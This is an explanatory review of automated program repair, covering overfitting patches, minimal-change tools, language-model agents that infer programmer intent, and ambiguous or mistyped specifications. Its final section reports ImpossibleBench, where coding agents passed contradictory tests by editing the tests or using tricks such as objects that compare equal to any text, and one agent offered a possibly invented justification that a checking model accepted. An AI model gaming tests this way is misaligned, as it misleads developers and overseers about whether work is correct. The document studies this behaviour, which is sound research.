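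The three tests look for "?" in "ab?", "?" in "ab?c" and "!" in "!ab", and the first one fails. An overfitting patch could return TRUE whenever the character is "?" or "!". A rule that favours small changes would reject this patch, because changing `<` to `<=` is a smaller change that makes the loop reach the last character.

But all three tests expect TRUE. Changing the final FALSE to TRUE is just as small a patch and also passes them, but it makes the function return TRUE whether or not the string contains the character. (The smallest fix that Gao and colleagues give, `i<=k`, passes too, though it reads one position past the end of the string.) Choosing the smallest patch rules out the elaborate special case but doesn't distinguish between the two one-token patches.

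DirectFix can repair several lines at once, but Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic Programming* that solving the constraints takes too much computation for it to scale to large programs. Its successor, Angelix, still favors small changes but first works out what values the suspect expressions need to take, which makes the problem smaller.

Le and colleagues tested Angelix on 315 of the student programs and on 651 faulty entries from an online programming contest, again holding back a second set of tests. They also tried replacing its solver with two that ignored the original expression, CVC4 and an enumerative solver. SemFix, an older tool from the same line of work, doesn't minimise changes either. The table shows how many patches failed at least one held-out test.

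| Tool | Student programs | Contest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with the enumerative solver | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

Angelix had the lowest rate of wrong patches on both sets, so staying close to the original probably helps. The comparison with the other two solvers is more informative than the one with SemFix, because those solvers worked from the same inferred values as Angelix, while SemFix differs from it in several ways. Le and colleagues suggest that the two solvers may have done worse partly because they ignore the original expression. Even so, more than half of Angelix's patches were wrong on each set.

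### Qlose and distance in behaviour

A small patch can change most of what a program does. Kali's Java version, for example, patched a chart-drawing method by inserting `if (true) return;` at the top, so the method never drew anything. The patch passed the tests because they checked only that drawing a chart raised no error.

Qlose, a tool that D'Antoni, Samanta and Singh presented in 2016, therefore uses two distances between the original program and the patched one. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) summarises both. The textual distance is zero if an expression is unchanged and otherwise equals the size of the expression after the patch. The behavioural distance compares the sequences of statements that the program runs before and after the patch, on inputs someone has tried. The chart patch has a small textual distance but a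 large behavioural one, because a test that used to run the whole drawing method now leaves it at once.

Neither distance helps with the triangle program. The wrong condition, with `2 == c`, is shorter than the correct one. The two patched programs run the same lines on all six tests, so their distance in behaviour is identical. They differ only on untested inputs such as 3, 4, 2. Adding the distances together can't show what the programmer wanted the program to do with those inputs.

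Xiong and colleagues tested both kinds of distance on 139 patches from earlier Java repair tools, 110 of them incorrect. A cut-off that rejected 56% of the incorrect patches would also have rejected 67% of the correct ones when distance was measured in the text, and 43% when it was measured in behaviour. They used each distance separately and chose a more general measure for the text, so this wasn't a test of Qlose. Using a single cut-off for many different bugs is also demanding, and the distances might still rank the candidate patches for one bug well.

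Their own method rejected the same share of incorrect patches and none of the correct ones. It also uses behaviour, but assumes that a correct patch should hardly affect tests that already passed and should clearly affect those that failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, correct patches changed the run of a passing test by 0.02 on average and that of a failing test by 0.19. For incorrect patches, the averages were 0.25 and 0.33. The method can wrongly reject a good fix that reorganises the code, and it rejected 16 of 194 patches written by developers.

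### Why more tests may not help

If six tests are too few, software can generate thousands more inputs, but each test also needs the correct output. Researchers call the difficulty of supplying that output the *oracle problem*. Test generators usually avoid this problem by running the current program and recording what it returns, which works well for catching later changes but badly when the program is already wrong.

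*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function that should add two numbers but subtracts when the first is 10. A test generator records the function's output as the expected answer. This works for 5 and 5, where the output is 10, but for 10 and 8 it records 2, so the new test passes only if the bug remains.

A patch can overfit by leaving part of the original fault in place or by breaking something that used to work. The triangle patch with `2 == c` does both, but generated tests help only with the second. A generated test for 3, 5, 5 would record the original program's output, "isosceles", which is correct, so the test would rule out the patch. A generated test for 5, 3, 5 would record "scalene", which is wrong, so the correct patch would fail it.

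Yu and colleagues tried to filter out such misleading tests. Their method adds generated tests one at a time and drops any test that leaves the repair tool unable to find a patch, on the theory that such a test contradicts the ones people wrote. They applied it to Nopol, a tool that repairs conditions in Java programs, on 224 real bugs. Nopol found patches for 42. Nineteen of these patches broke something that had worked, and the extra tests reduced the damage in 16 of them. Thirteen patches, including some of those 19, left part of the fault in place. The extra tests improved two of these 13 and made two others worse.

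Only one patch went from wrong to right. The developers fixed that bug by changing `fa * fb >= 0.0` to `fa * fb > 0.0`. Nopol first added the check `fa * fb < 0.0` before the old condition. No number satisfies both, so the code they guarded could never run. With the generated tests, Nopol added `fa * fb != 0.0` instead, which combined with the old condition has the same effect as the developers' fix.

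Generated tests also miss many faults. They revealed no fault in 16 of Nopol's 42 patches, but Yu and colleagues read those 16 and judged only two correct.

An auditor who has the developers' own fix is in a better position, because running the fixed program gives the right outputs. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, generated nearly 4.5 million tests this way and ran them on 638 patches from 14 repair tools. The tests caught 274 of the 381 patches that researchers had labelled as overfitting, and exposed 10 that the tools' creators had labelled correct. Reading a patch is evidently not a reliable check either. Three tools produced the same patch for one bug, and one tool's creators labelled it correct, another's overfitting and the third's unknown.

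Even then, the developers' fix only approximates what they intended. Ye and colleagues traced three false alarms to fixes that were imperfect or included an unrelated optimisation. This kind of audit is also possible only in retrospect, since anyone who already had the fix would not need the patch.

All of these tools predate the language models that now write patches, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often current systems fail. But the oracle problem does not depend on how a patch was written, and the same audit works on a patch from any source.

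### Clara and the nearest correct program

Preferring the smallest change works well for student exercises because a popular course has thousands of correct solutions to the same exercise. It works even though, as Gao and colleagues point out, repair tools usually assume a competent programmer whose code is almost right, and beginners' code often isn't.

Clara, a program repair tool (Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger, 2018, *Automated Clustering and Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments*), starts by sorting the correct solutions into groups. Two solutions go in the same group if they have the same arrangement of loops and Clara can pair up their variables so that both variables in each pair take the same values in the same order on a set of inputs. One exercise asks for the derivative of a polynomial, given as a list of coefficients. For the list 6.3, 7.6, 12.14, one student's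 variable `result` starts empty, then holds 7.6, then 7.6 and 24.28. Another student's `deriv` does the same, so the two programs match even though they are written differently.

Clara compares an incorrect attempt with each group in turn. For every variable, it lists expressions that would make the attempt match the group. It takes these expressions from any solution in the group and rewrites them with the student's variable names. A constraint solver then chooses the smallest set of compatible changes, and Clara uses the smallest repair found across all the groups.

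One student wrote a correct loop but returned `0.0` where the exercise asked for a list, and Clara changed this to `[0.0]`. Another attempt needed three changes: starting the loop at 1 instead of 0, appending each value to the list instead of assigning it to a position that didn't exist yet, and returning `[0.0]` when the list was empty. The student's loop and variable names stayed the same. A model answer would also have been correct, but it could have replaced the student's approach with a different one, which would do little to show the student where their reasoning went wrong.

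Gulwani and colleagues tested Clara on 4,293 incorrect attempts from an online Python course, with 12,973 correct ones to draw on. It repaired 97% of them, in 3.2 seconds on average. They inspected repairs by hand and judged 81% to be small and of good quality. In a separate trial, 52 people rated the usefulness of the feedback while they worked on exercises, giving it an average of 3.4 out of 5.

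DirectFix looks for the smallest change that passes the tests, whereas Clara looks for the smallest change that makes the program match one already known to work. The repaired program must also reproduce the working program's intermediate values, so a patch that only forces the right final answer will usually fail to match. Clara still judges correctness on a finite set of inputs, so the solutions it treats as correct could include one that fails on other inputs. Its larger limitation is that it needs many people to have solved the same problem already, and a developer fixing a bug in an ordinary program seldom has even one correct version to compare it with.

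## How do program repair systems infer what the programmer intended?

Clara relies on correct versions of the same program. Without one, a system can try to infer what the faulty code was supposed to do, write that down, and repair the code to match. Angelix did a narrow form of this by working out, from tests alone, which values a suspect expression needed to take. Language models can also use comments and other text that programmers write for one another. Since 2024, researchers have built repair systems that use these models to state the intended behaviour before changing any code.

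### The evidence for intent

A repair usually starts from a failing test or an *issue report*, in which a user or developer describes a problem. A test gives the exact answer for a few inputs, while a report covers more but is less precise. A report also normally describes how the whole program should behave, so the repair system has to infer what the one function it is changing should do. *Bug Report Specification Refinement with Trajectory Guidance for Automated Program Repair* (2026) warns that a system that infers this wrongly may remove the reported symptom without restoring the intended behaviour.

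Function names and comments also suggest what the programmer thought the code was doing. *Callers*, the parts of a program that use a function, show what the program relies on it to do, and neighbouring functions show how the project usually handles similar cases. In terms of Bayes' rule, these clues mostly inform the prior. The faulty code supplies the likelihood, because some intended programs are much more likely than others to be miswritten in this way.

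### SpecRover

*SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024) describes a repair system with several *agents*, language models that can use tools such as code search and take a series of steps on their own. One agent reads an issue report and writes a test that reproduces the problem. A second searches the project for relevant code and, for each function it reads, writes a short summary of how the function should behave once the issue is resolved. A third uses these summaries to write a patch.

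A reviewing agent then runs the test before and after the patch, compares the results with the issue report, and either approves the patch or explains what is wrong with it. It can also reject the test, since a model wrote that too. SpecRover runs the project's existing tests on approved patches. A correct fix sometimes has to break an old test, so if no patch passes after several attempts, a final agent reads the issue report and chooses among the candidates.

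In one bug report, scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, crashed when a user compared two lists of letters. The function `check_array` was trying to convert the letters to numbers. According to SpecRover's summary, the function should check such a list without converting it. The first patch fixed only one of the function's two conversions. The test still failed, so the reviewing agent pointed to the other conversion, and the next patch fixed both.

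Ruan and colleagues tested SpecRover on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 issues from real Python projects. It resolved 19.3% of them, while AutoCodeRover, the system they built it from, resolved 12.4%. AutoCodeRover used an older model, so part of the gain may come from the newer model rather than from inferring intent. A subset of 300 issues allows a fairer comparison. SpecRover resolved 31% of these, mostly using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two other systems using the same model resolved 26% and 27%. Ruan and colleagues report no trial of SpecRover without its summaries, so it is unclear how much the summaries contributed. SpecRover cost an average of $0.65 per issue.

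"Resolved" here means that the patch passed the developers' tests, which SpecRover was not given. Ruan and colleagues compared the 93 successful patches from the smaller set with the developers' own and judged only 56 equivalent. The other 37 were overfitting patches, although most changed the right function.

The reviewing agent helped, but not enough for a developer to rely on its approval. Among 119 issues with a reproducing test, 42 patches (35%) were correct. The agent approved 52 patches, of which 26 (50%) were correct, and rejected the other 16 correct ones. A reviewer that already knows the issue may see a fix in the patch that isn't there. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) proposes hiding the issue at first. A model sees only the patch and describes the problem the patch appears to solve, and the system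 then compares that description with the original report.

### AdverIntent-Agent and two readings of one bug

SpecRover infers one account of what each function should do. *Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes AdverIntent-Agent, which instead proposes three conflicting accounts and writes patches for each.

Their main example is a Java function, `countUpper`, that goes through a piece of text and counts certain letters. Its two important lines are:

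`for (int i = 0; i < s.length(); i += 2)`
`if (c == 'A' || c == 'e' || c == 'I' || c == 'o' || c == 'u')`

Here `c` is the letter at position `i`, counting from zero, and `i += 2` makes the loop check every other letter. In the failing test, the function should return 1 for "aBCdEf", but it returns 0.

A model's first guess is that the function should count every uppercase vowel, which would make both lines wrong. The system then prompts the model for another guess at what the programmer meant, assuming the first is incorrect. The second guess is uppercase vowels at even positions, which would make only the list of letters wrong. The third is vowels of either case at even positions.

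A second agent writes tests for each reading. It keeps the inputs the same and changes the expected answers, which shows how far the readings differ. If a new reading disagrees with the first on fewer than a third of the tests, the system requests another. A third agent lists likely causes of the bug under each reading, writes a patch for each cause, and revises the patches when they fail.

The table shows what each version returns for the original test and for one of the generated inputs. The second row replaces `'e'` with `'E'`, the smallest change that passes the original test. This change is not one of the system's patches.

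| Version of `countUpper` | "aBCdEf" (should be 1) | "AeioOU" (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest change that passes the test | 1 | 1 |
| Every uppercase vowel | 1 | 3 |
| Uppercase vowels at even positions | 1 | 2 |
| Vowels of either case at even positions | 2 | 3 |

The second reading is correct. The smallest change that passes the test is not enough, because the test contains no uppercase O or U. A model that recognises the letters as vowels corrects all of them. A patch based on the first reading also passes the test, but it breaks a loop that was correct. The `i += 2` in the original code is a reason to doubt that reading, since a programmer who wanted to check every letter had no reason to write it. Both readings pass the test, so a developer would have to choose between them. Ye and colleagues argue that comparing short descriptions of intent is easier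 than comparing patches.

Ye and colleagues tested AdverIntent-Agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. Given the faulty class (a unit of Java code that groups related functions) but not the faulty lines, it correctly repaired 77 of 835 bugs, compared with 74 for the best earlier system. Given the faulty lines as well, it repaired 141, fewer than RepairAgent's 164 or ChatRepair's 162. On HumanEval-Java, a set of 164 small programs with planted bugs, including `countUpper`, it repaired 105 without the faulty lines, compared with 102 for the best rival.

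The researchers counted a patch as correct if it matched the developer's fix exactly or if two of them agreed that it was equivalent. They counted a bug as repaired if at least one of its patches was correct, so these scores leave out the work of choosing the correct patch from the others. The system used about 438,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per Defects4J bug, over three times as many as Cigar, which repaired 69 of the bugs.

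Ye and colleagues also checked whether the guesses matched the developer's intent for 300 of the Defects4J bugs. The first guess matched in 62% of cases, and at least one of the three matched in 82%. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o judged the matches against descriptions that a model had written from the developers' patches. The extra guesses raised the number of repaired bugs in the sample from 36 to 43, but the system had a matching description for 245 bugs and repaired fewer than a fifth as many. A correct one-sentence description can leave out a detail needed for the repair, and the system also has to find the faulty lines.

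### VibeRepair

In *Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair*, Zhu, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026) fix bugs by correcting a written specification of the code. Their system, VibeRepair, first has a model describe the faulty function in a fixed format: its purpose, inputs, outputs and step-by-step behaviour. The researchers expect this description to contain the bug. The model then reads the failing tests, infers what the function should have done, finds where the description is wrong, and rewrites it. It then writes new code from the corrected description. If that code fails a test, the model revises the description again.

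One bug concerned a function that prepares the options a user types after a command. It split `--foo=bar` at the equals sign even when the program did not recognise `--foo` as an option. A model asked to fix the code directly tidied up the text handling but kept the split. VibeRepair's first description of the intent was also wrong. It treated everything after an unrecognised option as ordinary text and so mishandled a later `-a`, which the failing test exposed. Under the revised description, the function processes options from left to right and, when a setting called `stopAtNonOption` is on, stops at the first non-option without reclassifying what came before. Code written from that description passed all the tests.

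Zhu and colleagues compared VibeRepair with ReinFix, an earlier system that edits code directly, using GPT-4o for both. On the 391 bugs in an older version of Defects4J, VibeRepair repaired 174 correctly and ReinFix 146. On 438 bugs added later, VibeRepair repaired 178 and ReinFix 145. The researchers gave the systems the locations of the faulty lines, took the other systems' scores from earlier papers, and judged by hand whether each patch was equivalent to the developer's. On the later bugs, VibeRepair cost an average of $0.074 per bug.

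When the default process fails, VibeRepair can also search the project and similar past fixes, using tools and examples taken from ReinFix. Without this help, it repaired 147 of the older bugs and 167 of the later ones, so the specification step did about as well as ReinFix's full method on the older bugs and clearly better on the later ones.

The gains may not carry over to code outside a model's training data. The Defects4J fixes have been public for years, so some of them may have been in that data. In a test on 27 newer bugs with a different model, VibeRepair and ReinFix each repaired 10. This shows no advantage for either, but the sample is too small to show that they are equally good.

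### Prometheus

A description in ordinary language can be too vague to check. *Project Prometheus* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses Gherkin, a format that describes behaviour in steps beginning "Given", "When" and "Then". Software can connect each step to code and run the description as a test. One agent infers this description from the failing test and the code, a second checks it, and a third repairs the program.

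For a bug in Mockito, a Java testing tool, one scenario in the description required a certain Mockito class to load without an error when JUnit, another testing tool, was missing. Another scenario required Mockito to keep retrying after a failed check. Without the description, the repairing agent deleted the code that mentioned JUnit, which stopped the crash but also removed the error handling. With the description, the agent kept the error handling and made the code look for JUnit only when the program ran.

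Wang and Huang report correct repairs for 639 of 680 Defects4J bugs, or 94%, judging each patch against the developer's fix. They present this as an upper bound on how well the system would work in practice, because the second agent checked descriptions against the developer's corrected program, which nobody has when a repair is still needed. It accepted a description only if the description failed on the faulty program and passed on the corrected one. Wang and Huang also told the repairing agent which file to change.

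The total combines two runs. The agent first repaired 520 bugs without descriptions. Wang and Huang then gave it descriptions for the 160 it had missed, and it repaired 119 of those. They attribute these repairs to the descriptions, but they report no second attempt without descriptions, so some of the 119 may have come from trying again. A different model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the descriptions, and its diagnosis of each bug may also have helped. The full process used about 5.8 million tokens per bug, more than half of them to check descriptions.

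### Can the inferred intent inherit the bug?

All four systems use faulty code to infer what it should have done. One risk is that the model describes what the code does and presents that as what the programmer wanted.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect using programs that five language models had written incorrectly. They asked each model to write tests for the task. The tests caught 25% of the faults when the model worked in a fresh session with only the task description, and 14% when it worked in the session where it had written the faulty code. In a separate comparison using fresh sessions, showing the model the faulty code as well as the description lowered detection by 13 percentage points on average. When the model was asked to summarise the code first, detection was 15.5 points lower than with the description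 alone. Tests written from deliberately vague descriptions without the code caught more faults than tests written from full descriptions with it.

This is a serious problem for any system that infers intent mainly by summarising code, though models don't always follow the code. *Specify What?* (2024) gave models faulty C programs and asked for formal specifications. When the bug was obvious, the models more often ignored it and specified the behaviour suggested by names and other wording. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found the opposite tendency when models judged whether a test's expected answer was right. They were less accurate when the code they saw was faulty. Some of the difference probably comes from how visible the bug is and how informative the names are.

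Repair systems also have an advantage over the models in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, because they have a failing test or a report showing that something is wrong. VibeRepair can start from a description that contains the bug because the failing test contradicts that description. The risk of mistaking a bug for intended behaviour is greatest when no test or report covers it.

Tests generated from faulty code can also encode a mistaken expectation and later reject a correct fix. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects and had a model write tests for the faulty versions. Between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. Most of the harmful tests would still have rejected a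 correct fix after several later changes to the project. The model had to revise each test until it passed on the current code, as existing test generators do, and this requirement encourages harmful tests.

One defence is to check each inferred condition against what the program actually does. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Enhancing Program Repair with Specification Guidance and Intermediate Behavioral Signals*, have a model choose checkpoints inside a faulty program and write conditions that should hold there. They then run the tests and calculate two shares for each condition:

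α = passing runs where the condition holds / passing runs that reach the checkpoint

β = failing runs where the condition holds / failing runs that reach the checkpoint

One program repair system keeps a condition only if it holds often in runs that gave the right answer and rarely in runs that failed. Conflicting with many correct runs suggests that the condition is wrong. If it often holds in failing runs, it doesn't separate them from the correct ones. Checking the failing runs also tends to remove conditions copied from the bug, since those usually hold there too.

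The filter cannot distinguish between two plausible readings that the tests don't separate. For `countUpper`, the failing test violates both "the result is the number of uppercase vowels" and "the result is the number of uppercase vowels at even positions". Both conditions have a β of zero, and the example has no passing test from which to calculate α. Prometheus's requirement that a description fail on the faulty program cannot distinguish between such readings either.

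### Null pointers and missing brackets

Writing a specification takes time and money, and some bugs can be fixed without one. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Oracle Labs, Oracle's research group. The researchers had a model write formal conditions for faulty Java functions and added these to the prompts of Cigar, the repair system mentioned above. With the conditions, Cigar produced a patch that passed all the tests for 75 of 257 Defects4J bugs, up from 63.

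| Type of bug | Total | Without specifications | With specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Index out of bounds | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Logic error | 145 | 30 | 34 |
| String manipulation | 12 | 1 | 6 |

A null pointer error occurs when a program tries to use a value that isn't there. The usual repair is to check for the missing value, which the error message already indicates, so a specification adds little. String errors concern how a program handles text. In one, a function returned `java.lang.Object<$1` without the closing bracket, and the inferred specification required the result to end with `>`. This gave the model general information about the output that "wrong answer" would not have.

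These numbers are small, and the system used a specification only after a first attempt had failed, so the extra attempt may explain part of the gain. They also count patches that passed the tests, and Chandramohan and colleagues found that some of those were wrong. One function should have changed "mb" to "m2" only at the end of a word. The inferred specification and the patch were both incorrect, and the patched function gave the wrong result for "mb123", but no test covered such a word. Another function should have returned a whole number or a decimal depending on the text it received. The only relevant test used 4.5, and the specification and the patch both treated the answer as always a decimal. In this case, the error in the inferred intent came from a gap in the tests rather than a bug in the code. Chandramohan and colleagues concluded that a person still needs to correct the specification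 or the patch.

### Compared with the smallest change

Inferring intent helps most when the correct repair is large. On the older Defects4J bugs, VibeRepair repaired 39 that required changes to more than one function, while ReinFix repaired 22. On bugs that needed only one changed line, ReinFix repaired 57 and VibeRepair 53. A description of the goal can guide changes to several functions that must work together, whereas a rule favoring small changes gives little guidance on how they should do so.

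An inferred description of what the code should do can also rule out a small change that happens to pass. In a charting program, the version of Prometheus's repair agent that worked without this description removed the check that a new value was larger than the current maximum. This fixed the reported problem but would have let a smaller value replace the maximum. The description included that case, so the agent that had it kept the check.

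The new risk is that the system repairs the program to match a requirement nobody had. For a bug in how a Java library compared values, Prometheus's description required lists and arrays to behave alike, and the patch handled both. The developer's fix covered only lists. Wang and Huang consider the patch better than the developer's, and the developer may have overlooked arrays. But the second agent should have rejected any scenario that actually tested arrays, because that scenario should have failed on the developer's version. The check therefore seems to have missed the extra requirement. Wang and Huang also found that when a model's description was too broad, the repairing agent rewrote whole functions or classes to satisfy it.

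A repair system can also understand the intent correctly and still write incorrect code. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes patches by language models that change the right place in broadly the right way but add a condition the developer didn't want or set a limit in the wrong place. Some of these patches pass every test, so to find the mistake, someone has to compare the patch with the fix the developer intended.

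## What if the specification itself is wrong?

Most of the repair systems described so far treat the failing test or issue report as correct and look for the fault in the program. But people also make mistakes in specifications. Suppose the shopkeeper asks a model for a pricing program and describes the offer as "10% off and free packing for orders over 50". This is ambiguous, because the discount could apply to every order or only to those over 50. To help, the shopkeeper adds an example in which an order of 80 comes to 27, having swapped the digits of 72. The description also fails to mention that the shop sells gift cards, which are never discounted.

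A program could follow all of this exactly and still not do what the shopkeeper wanted. It could take 10% off small orders, charge 27 for an order of 80, and sell a gift card worth 100 for 90. The ambiguous wording permits the intended program, so the system has to work out which reading the shopkeeper meant. The mistyped example rules out the intended program, so the system has to override the example. The gift cards are harder, because the shopkeeper wasn't thinking about them and nothing in the description suggests that they matter.

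### Ambiguous descriptions

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, which rewrites an ambiguous description so that a language model interprets it as the user intended. SpecFix uses the examples of inputs and outputs that people often include, which models can overlook, as evidence of that intent. One description asked for a program to delete "repeating" connections from a graph (a set of points and the connections between them). This could mean deleting every copy of a repeated connection or every copy except the first. The example showed that no copy should remain, but all 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from the description kept the first one.

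SpecFix begins by having a model write 20 programs from the description. It runs them on a set of test inputs and groups together the programs that give the same outputs, so each group represents one reading. It then measures how divided the programs are by their *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of programs in a group and Σ means adding up over the groups. If all the programs behave alike, H is zero. Another description said to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Two of the 20 programs did both things to the vowels, as the example required, while the other 18 swapped the case of the consonants only. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split.

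Entropy can't reveal the problem with the graph description, where the programs all agreed but were wrong. SpecFix therefore also measures how many of the user's examples the programs satisfy. SpecFix selects the largest group that satisfies all of them. If no group does, it takes a program from the largest group and has the model fix it to match the examples.

SpecFix then gives the model the selected program, the rejected ones and their outputs, and the model makes the smallest change to the description that allows the selected program and excludes the rest. SpecFix samples another 20 programs to test the new wording, and can repeat the process up to three times. In the vowel example, adding the word "Additionally" was enough to show that there were two separate steps. In the graph example, SpecFix added "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input." DeepSeek-V3 then wrote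 correct programs for both.

Comparing two programs can be easier than reasoning about an example directly. One description asked for the surface area of a pyramid but didn't say whether the height was vertical or measured along the slope. For a square base with sides of 3, a height of 4 gives an area of 33 if measured along the slope and about 34.6 if vertical. μFix, a rival to SpecFix, had the model analyse why its programs failed the example, and the model attributed the failure to rounding. SpecFix repaired a program first, and the difference between the old and new versions showed that the description didn't specify which height to use.

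Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. SpecFix changed about 24% of the descriptions. On these, the share of generated programs that passed every hidden test rose on average by a third of its starting value. For the 33 HumanEval+ descriptions that DeepSeek-V3 changed, the share rose from 46% to 67%. Across all the problems, the average gain was about 3.6 percentage points. (The paper reports an absolute increase of 4.3%, but its scores give that figure only as a relative increase.) Simply asking a model to find and resolve ambiguity made the results slightly worse in all six combinations of model and problem set. When asked this way, GPT-4o judged 83% of the MBPP+ descriptions ambiguous.

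Descriptions rewritten by one model improved other models' success rates by 9.6% on average, so at least some of the ambiguity was in the text itself. However, DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse on HumanEval+ with descriptions rewritten by the other two models.

A separate trial with GPT-4o on HumanEval+ helps explain where the improvement comes from. Making the programs agree with one another raised the score by only 0.9%, making them satisfy the examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. This fits Bayes' rule, since the most common reading among 20 programs reflects the model's prior, whereas an example is evidence from the user. When a description has no examples, SpecFix can only rewrite it to match what the model already tends to assume.

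SpecFix also assumes the examples are correct. Given the shopkeeper's order of 80 that comes to 27, it would look for a description that makes 27 the right price.

### One mistyped example in five

Programming by example, in which a system writes a program from pairs of inputs and outputs, has the same weakness if the program must reproduce every pair. Handa and Rinard (2020), in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, allow the program to get some examples wrong. One version of their method chooses the program *p* with the lowest value of

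loss(p) + λ × complexity(p)

The loss measures how badly the program fits the examples, and the complexity can be the program's size. The number λ (lambda) sets how much extra size is worth accepting for a better fit.

Suppose a user wants surnames from a list of names and gives five examples: Ada Lovelace becomes "Lovelace", Alan Turing "Turing", Edsger Dijkstra "Dijkstra", Barbara Liskov "Liskov", and Grace Hopper "Hoper". The last output is missing a *p*. The table compares three programs, with sizes chosen for illustration. The loss is the number of examples a program gets wrong, and the program with the lowest total in each column is selected.

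| Program | Loss | Size | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the text after the space | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | **2.5** | 10 |
| The same, but return "Hoper" for Grace Hopper | 0 | 8 | **0.8** | 4 | 24 |
| Return the whole name | 5 | 1 | 5.1 | 5.5 | **8** |

When λ is small, the winning program is the one that memorises the typo, much as an overfitting patch adds a special case to pass a test. When λ is large, the simplest program wins even though it gets every example wrong. The intended program wins for any λ between 0.2 and 2, but a system that required a match on all five examples could never choose it.

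This is another form of Bayes' rule. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and λ times the complexity is the negative logarithm of the prior, the program with the lowest total is the most probable one. Using size as the complexity means assuming that people usually want simple programs.

Handa and Rinard's algorithm builds a compact network covering all the programs up to a size limit and groups those that give the same outputs on the example inputs. Every program in a group has the same loss, so the algorithm needs only the simplest one from each group and doesn't have to score every program separately.

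Counting wrong examples penalizes a near miss as much as nonsense, whereas edit distance can penalize it less. Suppose the user had typed "Murray", Grace Hopper's maiden name, because she should appear under it. Counting gives the surname program a loss of 1, as it did for "Hoper", so with λ at 0.5 that program would still win, and a deliberate exception would be treated as a typo. With edit distance as the loss, the surname program's total rises to 7.5, because "Murray" is six edits from "Hopper", and a program with a special case for Grace Hopper wins with 4. For "Hoper", which is one edit away, the surname program still wins.

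In one experiment, Handa and Rinard took 16 text-processing problems with four to seven examples each and deleted one character from some or all of the outputs. With a loss function designed for single deletions, their system found a correct program for all 16 problems even when every output was damaged. With general edit distance, it did so for eight problems and needed two or three undamaged examples for the others. With a loss function that only counted how many examples a program got wrong, it needed between one and four undamaged examples. A program counted as correct if it matched the original undamaged examples, which is a fairly weak test with so few of them.

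The deletions were also artificial, and real users' mistakes are less regular. In a follow-up, *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (2021), Handa works out which loss function is best for a known source of errors and when more examples make a correct result more likely. A system that assumes the wrong kind of mistake loses some of that benefit, just as DWIM suited some typists better than others.

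### Tests that contradict the description

When the examples and the wording conflict, SpecFix follows the examples. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied the opposite case, in which the description is right and a test is wrong. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 hard contest-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and had a model alter the tests. In one version, the model changed a single expected answer. In the other, it added a copy of a test with a different expected answer, so the two tests contradicted each other.

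The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten attempts. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test conflicted with the described behaviour. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so Zhong and colleagues call the share of tasks passed the *cheating rate*.

When one expected answer in the SWE-bench tasks was wrong, the rates were:

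| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

GPT-5 passed 54% of the problems with contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Rates were much lower on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one wrong answer.

The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as recognising a particular test or returning an object that would test as equal to any text. Some cases looked more like a misreading. One task asked for code that replaced an outdated setting, `db`, with a newer one, `database`, but the altered test required `db` to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether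 the model invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A second model checking the work accepted the explanation.

On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording in the instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions asked the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so counting every pass as a violation seems harsh there. That objection doesn't apply to the SWE-bench rates above, which come from the strict instructions. Letting agents end the task and flag it for a person also lowered the rates on contradictory SWE-bench tests, from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

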